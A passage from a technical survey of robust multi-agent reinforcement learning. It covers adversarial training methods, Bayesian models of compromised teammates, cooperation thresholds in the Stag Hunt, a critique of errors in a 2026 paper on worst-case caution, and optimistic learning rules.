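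A table and a linear program don't work for a walking robot, whose positions and forces vary continuously. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the exact minimum with a second learner, an adversary that can push on the robot and whose reward is the negative of the robot's. The designer freezes the adversary and trains the robot for a while, then freezes the robot and trains the adversary, and repeats. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that errors in a simulator affect a robot much as extra forces would, so a robot that can withstand well-aimed pushes should also cope with friction or mass that differs from the simulator's.

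This connects learned adversaries to the uncertainty sets of robust Markov games. The range of forces the adversary may apply corresponds to the set's radius, and the adversary searches for the worst case that the robust backup would compute exactly. But a poorly trained adversary finds only mild disturbances, so the robot's record against it overstates how robust the robot is.

### Small shifts in the other agents' actions

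M3DDPG, which Shihui Li, Yi Wu and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies worst-case training to games with several learning agents. It builds on MADDPG, in which each agent has a policy and a critic that estimates the agent's future return from the state and all agents' actions. The agents use the critics only during training, so in deployment each agent can act on its own observations.

In M3DDPG, agent $i$'s critic is trained as if the other agents were about to deviate slightly in the direction that hurts agent $i$ most. The update first takes the actions $a_j$ that the others' current policies would choose. It then calculates how agent $i$'s estimated return would change if each of those actions changed a little, and moves each action a small step downhill:

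$$\hat a_j=a_j-\alpha\,\nabla_{a_j}Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_n),\qquad j\neq i.$$

The critic learns from the value of these shifted actions, and the agent improves its own policy against them. With $\alpha=0$ the method is ordinary MADDPG, and a larger $\alpha$ gives a stronger hedge. One gradient step also takes far less computation than a full search for the others' worst joint action at every update.

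Suppose a drone can fly close to its partner, for an estimated return of 10, or keep its distance, for 9. If it flies close, the return falls by 20 points for each metre the partner drifts in the bad direction. At a distance, it falls by only 5. With $\alpha=0.005$, the imagined drift is 0.1 metres when the drone flies close and 0.025 when it keeps its distance. The returns become 8 and about 8.9, so the drone learns to keep its distance.

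The step works less well in a team than against an opponent. If a partner's action is already the best one for the team and lies inside its permitted range, a smooth shared return has zero gradient there, so the imagined partner's action doesn't change. This is harmless when an opponent has already found its most damaging action, because there is nothing worse to prepare for, but in a team it can remove protection from the joint plan that depends most on the partner. In practice, learned critics are not perfectly flat and partners are not perfectly trained, so some shift usually remains.

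The small shift also requires actions that can change by small amounts, which isn't possible when a unit can only attack or retreat. To use M3DDPG in such games, Li and colleagues had to perturb the probabilities of the actions instead. They found that a large perturbation kept training in fully cooperative tasks from converging because it affects all the agents at once. They therefore used the largest perturbation that left cooperation intact. This fits their main objection to M3DDPG, that it treats every other agent as an adversary even though an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team.

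### A population of attackers with a budget

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, limit the attack differently. Their method, ROMANCE, lets an attacker change the team's actions completely, but no more than $K$ times in an episode. They limit the number of attacks because cooperative teams are so fragile that an unlimited attacker would destroy them. The team would then lose whatever it did, so it could not learn from losing.

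At each step, the attacker may choose one victim or none. A fixed rule then makes the victim take the action it estimates to have the lowest value. If the victim would have taken that action anyway, the attack doesn't count against the attack budget. When the team's policies are held fixed, choosing victims is an ordinary single-agent problem. The attacker's state is the state of the game plus the number of attacks left, and its reward is the negative of the team's reward.

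An attacker in training tends to spend its budget in the first few steps. Yuan and colleagues correct this by charging it for departing from a reference distribution that rarely attacks. With $n$ agents, the reference gives each possible victim a probability of $\delta/n$ and holding back a probability of $1-\delta$. The resulting attacker chooses option $i$ with probability

$$v(i\mid s,k)\ \propto\ p_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,k,i)/\lambda\big),$$

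where $k$ is the remaining budget, $Q$ is the attacker's own value estimate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the charge. With four agents and $\delta=0.1$, the reference favours holding back over striking any particular agent by 0.9 to 0.025, or 36 to 1. A strike becomes as likely as holding back only when it is worth about $3.6\lambda$ more to the attacker. This saves the budget for moments when a wrong action does real damage.

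A team trained against one attacker can overfit to it. Yuan and colleagues note the same weakness in single-agent work, where training against one adversary doesn't reliably produce robustness to changed dynamics. ROMANCE therefore trains several attackers at once and rewards them for differing in which agents they attack in the same situation. It also keeps an archive of attackers from the whole run, because a team that has learned to resist the current attackers may have forgotten how to resist the early ones. Attackers in the archive are scored by the damage they do and by how much they differ from each other. The team trains against a selection from the archive, the attackers then train against the improved team, and the cycle repeats.

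The attackers are less varied than the word "population" suggests, because they differ only in which agents they attack and when. A fixed rule makes the victim take the action that its own value estimates rank lowest, and those estimates might be wrong. A saboteur that lures its teammates away over many steps could do more harm than one that takes the lowest-ranked action a few times. The attack budget suits brief faults and intermittent interference better than a robot that has permanently turned against its team.

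### Teammates with a hidden type

Li and colleagues model the permanent case as a Bayesian game, a framework that John Harsanyi developed in 1967 for players who lack information about each other. Each agent gets a hidden type at the start of an episode, 0 for cooperative or 1 for compromised, and keeps it until the episode ends. An adversary chooses a compromised agent's actions to minimise the team's return, and at most one agent is compromised in any episode. Work on ad hoc teamwork, where an agent cooperates with partners it hasn't trained with, also uses hidden types, but it assumes that the partners share the agent's goal.

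The types make it possible to separate two kinds of caution. Let $V_\theta$ be the team's return when the types are $\theta$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the adversary's policy. A team can choose its policy for the average over the types it expects beforehand, or for the average over the types that still seem likely given the history $H$:

$$\text{before play: }\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta\big],\qquad \text{during play: }\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta\big].$$

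Li and colleagues call these *ex ante* and *ex interim* robustness. Both assume the worst about what a compromised agent would do, but neither assumes every agent is compromised. *Ex interim* robustness also lets a team cooperate more closely with teammates who have behaved well. In the type notation, M3DDPG amounts to setting every type to 1.

In one of Li and colleagues' test games, two agents play 100 rounds. The game has two states, and in one of them the agents succeed when they choose the same action. In a simplified version with only that state, each success earns 1 point and healthy agents always choose action A. During training, Li and colleagues make the whole team healthy half the time and otherwise compromise one agent at random. A healthy agent in a pair therefore starts with a one-third belief (0.25/0.75) that its partner is compromised.

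An agent that assumes a hostile partner has to randomise evenly between A and B, since a saboteur who can predict its action will choose the other one. Randomising earns 50 points on average with any partner, including a willing one. An agent that weighs its beliefs about its partner does better to start with A, which earns an expected 2/3 of a point in the first round, compared with 1/2 for randomising. If the partner also chooses A, the agent has no reason to become more suspicious. A healthy partner never chooses B, so if the agent sees B, it knows that its partner is compromised and randomises from then on.

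| Policy | Score with a healthy partner | Worst score with a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Assume hostility and randomise | 50 | 50 |
| Always choose A | 100 | 0 |
| Choose A until the first mismatch, then randomise | 100 | 49.5 |

The saboteur does best by sabotaging the team immediately, because every round it pretends to cooperate earns the team a full point. So the agent that updates its beliefs gives up half a point in the worst case and gains 50 points when the partner is healthy. Real teammates' mistakes slow the learning but don't prevent it. If a healthy partner chose B by mistake 5% of the time and a saboteur always chose B, one mismatch would raise the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner is a saboteur from 33% to 91%.

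The example favours updating beliefs because all the rounds are worth the same. If the last round were worth 1,000 points, a saboteur would cooperate for 99 rounds and sabotage the hundredth. Its record until then would match a healthy partner's, so the agent's suspicion would still be one third and it would choose A. It would finish with 99 points, while an agent that randomised throughout would average about 550. Li and colleagues prove that the policy that uses updated beliefs does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst adversary "as time goes to infinity". The proof relies on beliefs converging to the true types, which requires a saboteur to behave differently from an ally early enough for the agent to make use of the difference.

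They also prove that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states, observations and actions. It may require randomising, as in the matching game, whereas ordinary fully cooperative problems always have an optimal deterministic joint policy.

To approximate the equilibrium, Li and colleagues train the team and the adversary together, updating the adversary more often so that the team always faces a nearly optimal attack. Exact Bayesian updating would require the agents to know each other's policies, so a neural network instead learns to predict the types from an agent's history, using the true types as labels in training. The agent's policy takes this prediction as an input. Their proof of convergence assumes, among other things, that a globally stable equilibrium exists, which is much of what one would want to prove. They also report that giving the adversary a much higher learning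 rate, as the theory recommends, made training unstable in some games.

### A penalty in place of an adversary

With $n$ agents, there are $2^n-1$ combinations in which at least one is compromised, or 1,023 for a team of ten. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that adversarial training has no good way to cover them. Treating every agent as hostile makes the team too pessimistic. Training on each combination separately leaves too little time for each, so the adversaries stay weak and the team is still vulnerable to a strong one.

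The paper's own method, MIR3, has no adversary. The team trains in the normal environment, but pays a penalty for letting its actions depend on what has happened so far. The penalty is proportional to the mutual information between the agents' histories $h$ and their joint action $a$:

$$I(h;a)=\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a\mid h)\,\|\,p(a)\big)\big],$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the team takes action $a$ overall and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a robot sees its teammate turn left half the time and right half the time. If it always copies the turn, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If it copies 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, the figure is 0.37, and if it ignores the teammate it is zero. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 1, always copying is better than ignoring the teammate only if it earns at least 0.69 more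 per step.

A compromised agent harms its teammates partly by changing what they see, which changes how they act, as with the units that followed their teammate out of the battle. Agents that react less to what they see are harder to mislead. The penalty also keeps the team close to actions that are useful in most situations, such as advancing and attacking in *StarCraft II*, while still allowing more elaborate tactics when they increase the reward enough. Computing mutual information exactly is impractical, so MIR3 subtracts an estimated upper bound on it from the reward. This works with any cooperative learning algorithm.

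The paper also claims a guarantee. Let $J^0$ be the team's return without an attack, plus a bonus for randomness in its policy. Let $J^\phi$ be the same quantity when the set of agents $\phi$ is compromised. Then

$$J^0+\mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\min J^\phi\big]\ \ge\ \sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t)\big].$$

The minimum is over the adversary's policies. The right-hand side uses only runs without an attack, so a team can maximise it without encountering an adversary. The derivation uses importance sampling, which reweights those runs by how much more or less likely an attacker would make each action.

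The inequality is a weak guarantee of robustness, because its left side includes the team's normal return and can be high even if the team collapses under attack. If rewards are never negative and the agents have finitely many actions, the inequality holds for every policy, regardless of how information relates to robustness. Under those conditions, the terms for the attack and for randomness can't be negative, so the left side is at least the normal return. The right side is at most the normal return, because the penalty can only lower it.

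In the matching game, for example, two agents that always choose A score 100 and incur no penalty, because their actions don't depend on the history. This is the best possible score under MIR3's objective. A saboteur then keeps the pair's score at 0, and the bound holds with both sides equal to 100.

MIR3 and the Bayesian method also use history in opposite ways. The Bayesian agent does well in the matching game because it notices the first mismatch and changes its behaviour, but MIR3 penalises that dependence on history. MIR3 is better suited to attacks that work by provoking a reaction. The bound can't establish which kind of attack is more common in real teams, so that has to be tested empirically.

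### Learning while the attack is under way

All these methods prepare a team in advance, and the adversarial ones let the designer control the adversary. In an August 2026 paper, Sun and Wang study what a team can learn during an attack that nobody can see. A central planner announces a joint action at every step. An unknown group of compromised agents, the same in every episode, may replace its own part of that joint action before the team acts. The planner observes the state, the joint action it announced and the reward, but never observes which agents are compromised or which actions the agents actually took.

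The best plan depends on what the attackers know. In the matching game, randomising guaranteed half a point per round because the saboteur had to choose without seeing the agent's choice. If the saboteur sees that choice first, it can always choose the other action, and no strategy guarantees more than zero. Sun and Wang show that when attackers see the plan first, the planner loses nothing by using a deterministic plan that depends only on the current step and state. The planner may have to randomise if attackers can't see the current plan.

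When some teammates are compromised, the problem is exactly a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. For each state and planned action, the set contains every mixture of the outcomes that the attackers could cause by changing their part of that action. The rectangular assumption is accurate here because a compromised teammate can react to every move, although it seemed too pessimistic for a slippery floor. The assumption would fail if the attackers had a budget for the whole episode, as in ROMANCE, unless the state also recorded the remaining budget.

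But the planner doesn't know this set, and it can't build one around a nominal model because every sample already includes the attackers' actions.

Sun and Wang measure success by security regret. Let $v^*$ be the best return that any policy can guarantee against the attackers. In episode $k$, let $W(\pi_k)$ be the return that the planner's policy guarantees and $m_k$ the expected return against what the attackers actually did. Then

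$$\underbrace{\sum_k\big(v^*-W(\pi_k)\big)}_{\text{security regret}}=\underbrace{\sum_k\big(v^*-m_k\big)}_{\text{return regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\big(m_k-W(\pi_k)\big)}_{\text{response gap}}.$$

The planner observes the rewards, so it can learn to reduce the return regret. It may have no information about the response gap, which is the difference between the attack that happened and the worst one that could have happened.

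Their proof uses a one-step game, which can be pictured as a plant with two valves, only one of which is safe. A healthy agent opens one of the valves. The other agent is compromised, and the planner knows this. The team earns 1 if the compromised agent behaves or if the healthy agent opened the safe valve, and 0 otherwise. If the compromised agent behaves in every episode, the team always earns 1, so the return regret is zero and the rewards contain no information about which valve is safe. Whatever the planner does, its security regret in the two possible versions of the plant adds up to the number of episodes. After 1,000 episodes without a loss, the expected security regret is therefore at least 500 in one of the two versions.

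So no algorithm can promise security from experience alone if the attackers may hold back. Sun and Wang's positive result is that an algorithm can control everything else. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ joint actions, the expected security regret is at most of the order of

$$H^2S\sqrt{AK}+\text{the expected response gap},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm keeps a collection of candidate models that fit the data so far, and in each episode draws a policy from a distribution chosen to balance good predicted returns against learning more. It never tries to work out who is compromised. If the attackers always respond in the worst possible way, the response gap is zero and the average security regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

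The bound improves on the closest earlier one, which adapts work by Appel and Kosoy, by a factor of $\sqrt S$, but it is still far from practical. With two agents, two actions each, ten steps and ten states, Sun and Wang's explicit constants make it better than the trivial bound $HK$ only after about 84 billion episodes. Proof constants are usually loose, so this figure doesn't predict how many episodes the algorithm would need in practice. However, $A$ counts joint actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents, and Sun and Wang don't establish an efficient method for an optimisation step the algorithm requires.

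The response gap is also an argument for adversarial training in simulation. An attacker in the field can behave well until it matters, which gives the team no chance to learn about the attack beforehand. In a simulator, the designer can make the adversary attack at full strength in every episode, which eliminates the gap. This works only to the extent that the learned adversary is close to the worst possible one. A weak adversary leaves its own gap, and a team that has beaten it many times may still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

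## The case that worst-case reasoning drives out cooperation

Training against saboteurs prepares a team for unreliable partners, but critics of worst-case training argue that the caution it teaches can stop agents from cooperating with partners who would have been reliable. Their usual example is the Stag Hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

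### The cooperation threshold

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below. Each cell gives the first hunter's reward, then the second's.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5, 5 | −5, 2 |
| Hunt hare | 2, −5 | 2, 2 |

Hunting stag is the cooperative action, and hunting hare is the safe one because it gives a reward of 2 whatever the partner does. The hunters aren't strictly a team, since their rewards differ when they choose different actions, but both like the same outcome best.

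If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $5q-5(1-q)=10q-5$ on average. This exceeds 2 when $q$ is above 0.7, so the cooperation threshold is 0.70. With a reward of $r_c$ for joint cooperation, $r_s$ for cooperating alone and $r_h$ for the safe action, the general formula is

$$p^*=\frac{r_h-r_s}{\Delta},\qquad \Delta=r_c-r_s.$$

Both hunters hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives both hunters a higher payoff. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric two-action game means that hunting hare is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to do either. Against such a partner, hunting stag earns 0 on average and hunting hare earns 2. Equivalently, hare is risk-dominant when the cooperation threshold is above one half.

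A maximin hunter always takes the safe action. Its worst possible partner never cooperates, so cooperating with probability $p$ gives an expected return of $2-7p$, which is highest at $p=0$. The partner's past behavior doesn't affect this calculation. Two maximin hunters therefore get 2 each, although they could get 5 each by cooperating.

### How a hedge moves the threshold

Most designers would hedge less heavily than this, by taking the worst case over a small set of partners around an estimate $\hat q$ of how often the partner cooperates. Let $V_C(q)$ be the value of cooperating, which rises with $q$, and $V_S$ the value of the safe action, which doesn't depend on $q$. For any set $\mathcal U$ that contains the estimate,

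$$\min_{q\in\mathcal U}V_C(q)\le V_C(\hat q),\qquad \min_{q\in\mathcal U}V_S=V_S.$$

The first inequality is strict if the set contains a partner who cooperates less than the estimate. Hedging can therefore switch an agent from cooperating to playing safe, but not the other way around.

With a total-variation radius of 0.1, the worst partner cooperates 10 percentage points less often than the estimate. The hunter cooperates only if $10(\hat q-0.1)-5$ is at least 2, so the threshold rises to 0.80. With 10% contamination, the partner follows the estimate with probability 0.9 and otherwise hunts hare. The condition becomes $10(0.9\hat q)-5\ge 2$, so the threshold is about 0.78. Both thresholds reach 1 when the radius is 0.3. With any larger radius, the hunter plays safe even if it estimates that the partner always cooperates.

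Contamination could not change which of the two robots' plans for moving a load ranked higher, but the hunter's worst outcome depends on which action the hunter chooses. It is −5 for cooperating and 2 for playing safe, so contamination lowers only the value of cooperating.

A higher threshold lowers a hunter's payoff only slightly when its partner's behaviour is fixed. A hunter with a total-variation radius of 0.1 that estimates its partner cooperates 75% of the time will not cooperate, and gets 2 per round. If the estimate is right, it would have averaged 2.5 by cooperating. If the true rate is 65%, cooperating would have averaged only 1.5, so not cooperating gains it half a point per round.

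The loss is larger when both hunters are learning. Suppose each starts by cooperating 75% of the time. Without a hedge, each finds cooperating slightly better, so both cooperate more and end up with 5 each. With the hedge, each values cooperating at 1.5, so both cooperate less and end up with 2 each. A half-point disagreement therefore leads each hunter to lose 3 points in every later round.

Joint cooperation is still a robust equilibrium at this radius, because a hunter whose partner always cooperates expects at least 4 in the worst case, which is better than 2. Hedging makes this equilibrium harder to reach and easier to leave, but removes it only when the radius exceeds 0.3. The argument also holds only in games with a safe action whose value doesn't depend on the partner. In some games without such an action, hedging raises payoffs.

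### Does ordinary learning lose cooperation?

Ganguly and colleagues start with a pair of agents that have already learned to cooperate and ask whether the cooperation survives while both keep learning. An agent that is still exploring sometimes takes the safe action at random, and its partner can't distinguish this from a change of strategy. A run of these random actions may make the partner more cautious, which gives the first agent a reason to become more cautious too.

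This danger is real near the threshold, where the advantage of cooperating is small compared with the noise. With a partner who cooperates 75% of the time, cooperating earns 0.5 more per round on average than the safe action, but the reward from cooperating has a standard deviation of about 4.3. An agent would have to cooperate for 75 rounds before the standard error of its average reward fell to 0.5, the size of the advantage.

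The paper's stronger claim is that cooperation between ordinary learners collapses exponentially and irreversibly. Its formula for the agent's probability of cooperating after $t$ episodes is

$$p(t)\approx p^*+\epsilon\,e^{-\lambda\delta t},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the initial margin above the threshold, $\delta$ is the partner's exploration rate and $\lambda$ depends on the learning rate and the payoffs. This quantity falls towards the threshold but never crosses it, so the formula doesn't describe a collapse.

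It also conflicts with the paper's own expression for the average learning signal, $(q-p^*)\Delta$, which favours cooperation whenever the partner's probability of cooperating is above the threshold. Exploration alone changes this only if it is very frequent. A partner that means to cooperate but chooses at random in a share $\delta$ of rounds still cooperates with probability $1-\delta/2$, which stays above 0.7 until it explores in 60% of rounds. Because the sign of the signal depends on the partner's behaviour, an agent that briefly becomes cautious can recover if its partner keeps cooperating, so the pair gets stuck in the safe equilibrium only if both agents become cautious.

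Ganguly's *Geometry-Aware, Adaptive Risk for Agents*, a later abstract that cites the paper, makes the more cautious claim that the cooperative equilibrium "can be exponentially unstable".

### The entropic value-at-risk paradox

The paper's second claim is that robust training makes the problem worse. The paper uses entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a risk measure that takes the worst average over all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the nominal one. EVaR is therefore a distributionally robust objective. The parameter $\beta$ sets the divergence limit at $\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$. At $\beta=0$ the agent maximises its ordinary average, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 it considers only the worst outcome that the nominal model allows.

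Ganguly and colleagues approximate the EVaR of a return by its mean minus $\beta$ times its standard deviation. In the Stag Hunt, the hunter then cooperates if

$$10q-5-10\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}\ \ge\ 2.$$

The safe action has no variance, so the penalty applies only to cooperating. This raises the threshold for every positive $\beta$, which the paper calls the EVaR paradox. The claimed direction is correct, and the result is a special case of the inequality above.

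The size of the effect is wrong in the paper. At $\beta=0.1$ its definitions imply a threshold of about 0.744. Its printed formula is

$$p^*+\frac{\beta\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}}{\Delta},$$

which gives 0.705. The formula divides by the payoff spread $\Delta$ once too often. One way to see the error is to multiply every payoff by ten, which should leave the threshold unchanged because it only changes the units. In the printed formula, the shift becomes ten times smaller.

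The approximation is also too mild. Even for a normally distributed return, the factor in front of the standard deviation should be $\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}}$, or about 0.46 at $\beta=0.1$. Applying the exact definition of EVaR to the partner's two actions gives a threshold of about 0.874.

| Hedge against the partner's behaviour | Cooperation threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| EVaR, $\beta=0.1$, printed formula | 0.705 |
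| EVaR, $\beta=0.1$, mean minus $\beta$ standard deviations | 0.744 |
| Contamination, 10% | 0.78 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 0.80 |
| EVaR, $\beta=0.1$, exact | 0.874 |

The exact EVaR threshold is the highest in the table, but it stays below 1 for every $\beta$ below 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence excludes actions that the estimate gives zero probability, so a hunter who is certain that its partner will cooperate also cooperates, however large the radius. A total-variation hedge above 0.3 stops even a hunter with that certainty from cooperating.

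### Damping the updates instead of the returns

The proposed remedy is to leave the returns alone and make the learning updates robust. The algorithm, RATTL, keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often the partner cooperates. Each time the agent cooperates, RATTL multiplies the learning signal by a trust factor,

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

The agent learns at full speed from a predictable partner and more slowly from an erratic one. Updates after the safe action keep their full size because the partner adds no noise to them. The damping is mild, since at $\beta=1$ the damping factor never falls below 0.8.

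Ganguly and colleagues claim to prove that this lowers the cooperation threshold to about $p^*-\beta p^*(1-p^*)/\Delta$. They then give predictions for three games at $\beta=1$, listing payoffs in the order $r_c$, $r_h$, $r_s$. Only the last prediction, as printed, follows from the theorem.

| Game and payoffs | Undamped threshold | Printed prediction | Value from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (5, 2, −5) | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
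| "Chicken" (4, 2, −1) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Pure coordination (3, 1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The percentages printed beside these predictions are also mislabelled. The 17% given for the Stag Hunt is the fall in the threshold from 0.70 to 0.58, but the paper presents it as the growth of the region in which agents cooperate. By the theorem's figures, that region grows by 7%. The game labelled Chicken is another Stag Hunt, because the best reply to a cooperating partner is to cooperate, whereas in Chicken it is to defect.

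A more basic problem is that the theorem needs an assumption it doesn't state. Policy-gradient learning compares each reward with a baseline $b$, which in RATTL is an average of past rewards, and makes an action more likely if it beats the baseline. The condition for cooperation in the paper's proof rearranges to

$$10q-5\ \ge\ 2+\beta q(1-q)(2-b).$$

If the baseline equals the safe payoff of 2, the last term disappears and damping has no effect on the threshold. With $\beta=1$, the threshold rises to 0.74 if the baseline is 0 and falls to 0.63 if it is 5. The theorem's formula is correct to first order only if the baseline is 3, one point above the safe payoff.

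If the baseline equals the agent's current average return, damping doesn't move the threshold. The cooperative action then beats the baseline exactly when it beats the safe action, and shrinking the signal can't change its sign. The method works as intended only while the baseline still reflects earlier, higher rewards. After a long period of successful cooperation the baseline is near 5, so the safe payoff looks poor by comparison and the agent tolerates more failures. The paper focuses on this situation, and the extra tolerance might help two learners through a period of low rewards. But the effect fades as those rewards enter the average.

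### The experiments and welfare measures

In the main experiment, agents train for 3,000 episodes of the Stag Hunt. RATTL with $\beta=1$ settles on cooperation, and RATTL with $\beta=-1$, which amplifies the signal, settles on the safe action. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, cooperates in about 63% of cases.

However, the partner in this experiment doesn't learn. It draws a new random strategy at every step, with no preference for either action, so it cooperates about half the time. The agent's best reply is the safe action, which earns 2, while cooperation earns 0 on average. RATTL's steady cooperation is therefore a mistake for the agent, though it raises the two hunters' combined reward from 0.5 to 3.5. The experiment doesn't include mutual learning, which is the paper's explanation for the collapse of cooperation.

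The risk labels are inconsistent, which makes the results harder to interpret. Positive $\beta$ is defined as risk-averse, but $\beta=1$ is labeled risk-seeking in the main experiment. In a further experiment with five kinds of agent, $\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$ are labeled risk-averse and $\beta=-1$ risk-seeking. There, cooperation by the agents labeled risk-averse falls to about one half when partner noise is 40%. This supports the EVaR argument if those agents hedge their returns, as the paper's description suggests. But the risk-neutral agents still cooperate more than 90% of the time under the same noise, which is evidence against the claim that ordinary learners' cooperation collapses.

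The paper also says that prosocial agents, which put weight on their partner's reward, stop cooperating under heavy noise, but it reports no experiment with them. They would be a natural comparison, because an agent that maximises the two hunters' average reward has a threshold of only 0.35 in this game.

To measure how much reward is lost to caution, Ganguly and colleagues define the Price of Paranoia as the pair's total reward divided by what it would be if the agent played maximin against the same partner. They use it alongside the established Price of Anarchy, which is the best possible total reward divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the Price of Anarchy is 10/4, or 2.5. The difference between 10 and 4 is the "cooperation window", the gain available over two cautious players.

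The paper states that the Price of Paranoia is never below 1, but this is false in its main example. If the agent plays safe and the partner cooperates with probability $q$, their total reward is $4-7q$, which is zero at $q=4/7$ and negative above it, because a partner who cooperates with a safe player gets −5. If the partner always cooperates, the measure is $10/(-3)$, or about −3.3. In the reported results, the Price of Paranoia multiplied by the Price of Anarchy is always about 5.3. The two columns therefore appear to measure the same total reward, so RATTL's lead on both is one finding.

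A formula for the best amount of damping has a similar flaw. It comes from a bound on lost welfare,

$$W\big(1-e^{-\beta\varepsilon}\big)+\frac{c\,e^{\beta}}{T},$$

where $W$ is the cooperation window, $\varepsilon$ limits the partner's drift, $T$ is the training time and $c$ is a constant. The text says that the first term falls as $\beta$ rises, but it rises, as does the second, so the bound is lowest with no damping. Replacing $1-e^{-\beta\varepsilon}$ with $e^{-\beta\varepsilon}$ would make the printed optimum correct, though the paper gives no derivation of such a bound.

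The April 2026 preprint and the May workshop version have the same threshold formula, table of predictions and change of labels. The elementary result that hedging a return against an uncooperative partner raises the cooperation threshold holds up, but the proposed cure and the welfare theory need repair before they can support any conclusion about robust training.

### Optimism as the opposite remedy

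Researchers had seen over-cautious agents in cooperative learning long before this, even without any hedge in the objective. Agents that learn separately begin by exploring at random, so in the Stag Hunt each hunter's partner at first cooperates about half the time. Cooperating then earns 0 on average, and both hunters learn to play safe. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as relative overgeneralisation, in which noise from the agents' exploration draws them to a robust but inferior joint policy.

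The usual remedy is to give bad results less weight. In distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2000, an agent raises its estimate of an action's value after a better result and ignores every worse one. This finds the best joint policy if the environment is deterministic and only one joint policy is optimal. If two are optimal, one agent may follow the first while another follows the second.

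Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, proposed a compromise in 2007. The agent learns from bad results, but more slowly. If $\delta$ is the difference between the latest reward and the current estimate, the one-step version is

$$Q(a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}Q(a)+\alpha\delta & \text{if }\delta\ge 0,\\ Q(a)+\beta\delta & \text{if }\delta<0,\end{cases}\qquad \beta<\alpha.$$

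They tested it in two games with three actions per player and a shared reward. In the Climbing game, the players receive a severe penalty if one of them deviates from the best joint action to a particular alternative, while a third action avoids large penalties. The Penalty game has two equally good joint actions, and the players receive a penalty of 100 if one plays its part of the first and the other plays its part of the second. Each percentage below is the share of 3,000 trials that ended on an optimal joint action.

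| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 12.1% | 64% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 95.8% | 50.6% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Ordinary learners settle on safer joint actions to avoid the penalties. Distributed Q-learning does well in the first game but no better than chance in the second, because agents that ignore penalties can't learn that they have chosen different optima. Matignon and colleagues also found that hysteretic learners did as well as a central learner when two predators had to catch a moving prey together, although each agent's table stored only a fifth as many values.

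These are strong results for agents learning together, but the method works by making agents overestimate their partners. In these tests, agents learned ten times faster from good news than from bad. At that ratio, a hunter in the Stag Hunt whose partner cooperates half the time comes to value cooperation at about 4.1, although its average payoff is 0, and the hunter's threshold for cooperating falls to about 0.19. Similarly, *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that misleading random rewards can still draw hysteretic learners to inferior policies.

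Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong first used leniency in evolutionary algorithms, and later researchers adapted it to reinforcement learning. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version in which the agent keeps a temperature $T$ for each action in each situation. It ignores a bad result with probability $1-e^{-KT}$, where $K$ is a constant, and the temperature falls as the agent gains experience. With $K=2$, a starting temperature of 1 and a 10% cut at each update, the agent ignores 86% of bad results at first, half after ten updates and about 1% after fifty.

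A lenient hunter ignores its partner's early mistakes, then judges the partner by its average behaviour. Once the leniency ends, the hunter's threshold returns to 0.70. This works well if the partner has learned to cooperate by then, but if the partner is still unreliable, the hunter stops cooperating, having lost reward during training by being lenient.

### Risk-seeking values

These rules adjust the learning process without saying what the agents are trying to maximise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supply an objective. An optimistic agent imagines that the team will act somewhat better than its current policy $\pi$, and pays a penalty for imagining a policy $\hat\pi$ that is too different. For a single state, the value is

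$$V=\max_{\hat\pi}\Big\{\mathbb E_{a\sim\hat\pi}[Q(a)]-\tfrac1\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi)\Big\}=\tfrac1\beta\ln\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[e^{\beta Q(a)}\big].$$

This has the structure of a distributionally robust objective, but with a maximum instead of the minimum and a penalty instead of the fixed radius. The exponential gives good outcomes extra weight, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the value becomes the ordinary average.

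For one hunter in the Stag Hunt, the optimistic value of cooperating equals that of the safe action when

$$q\,e^{5\beta}+(1-q)\,e^{-5\beta}=e^{2\beta}.$$

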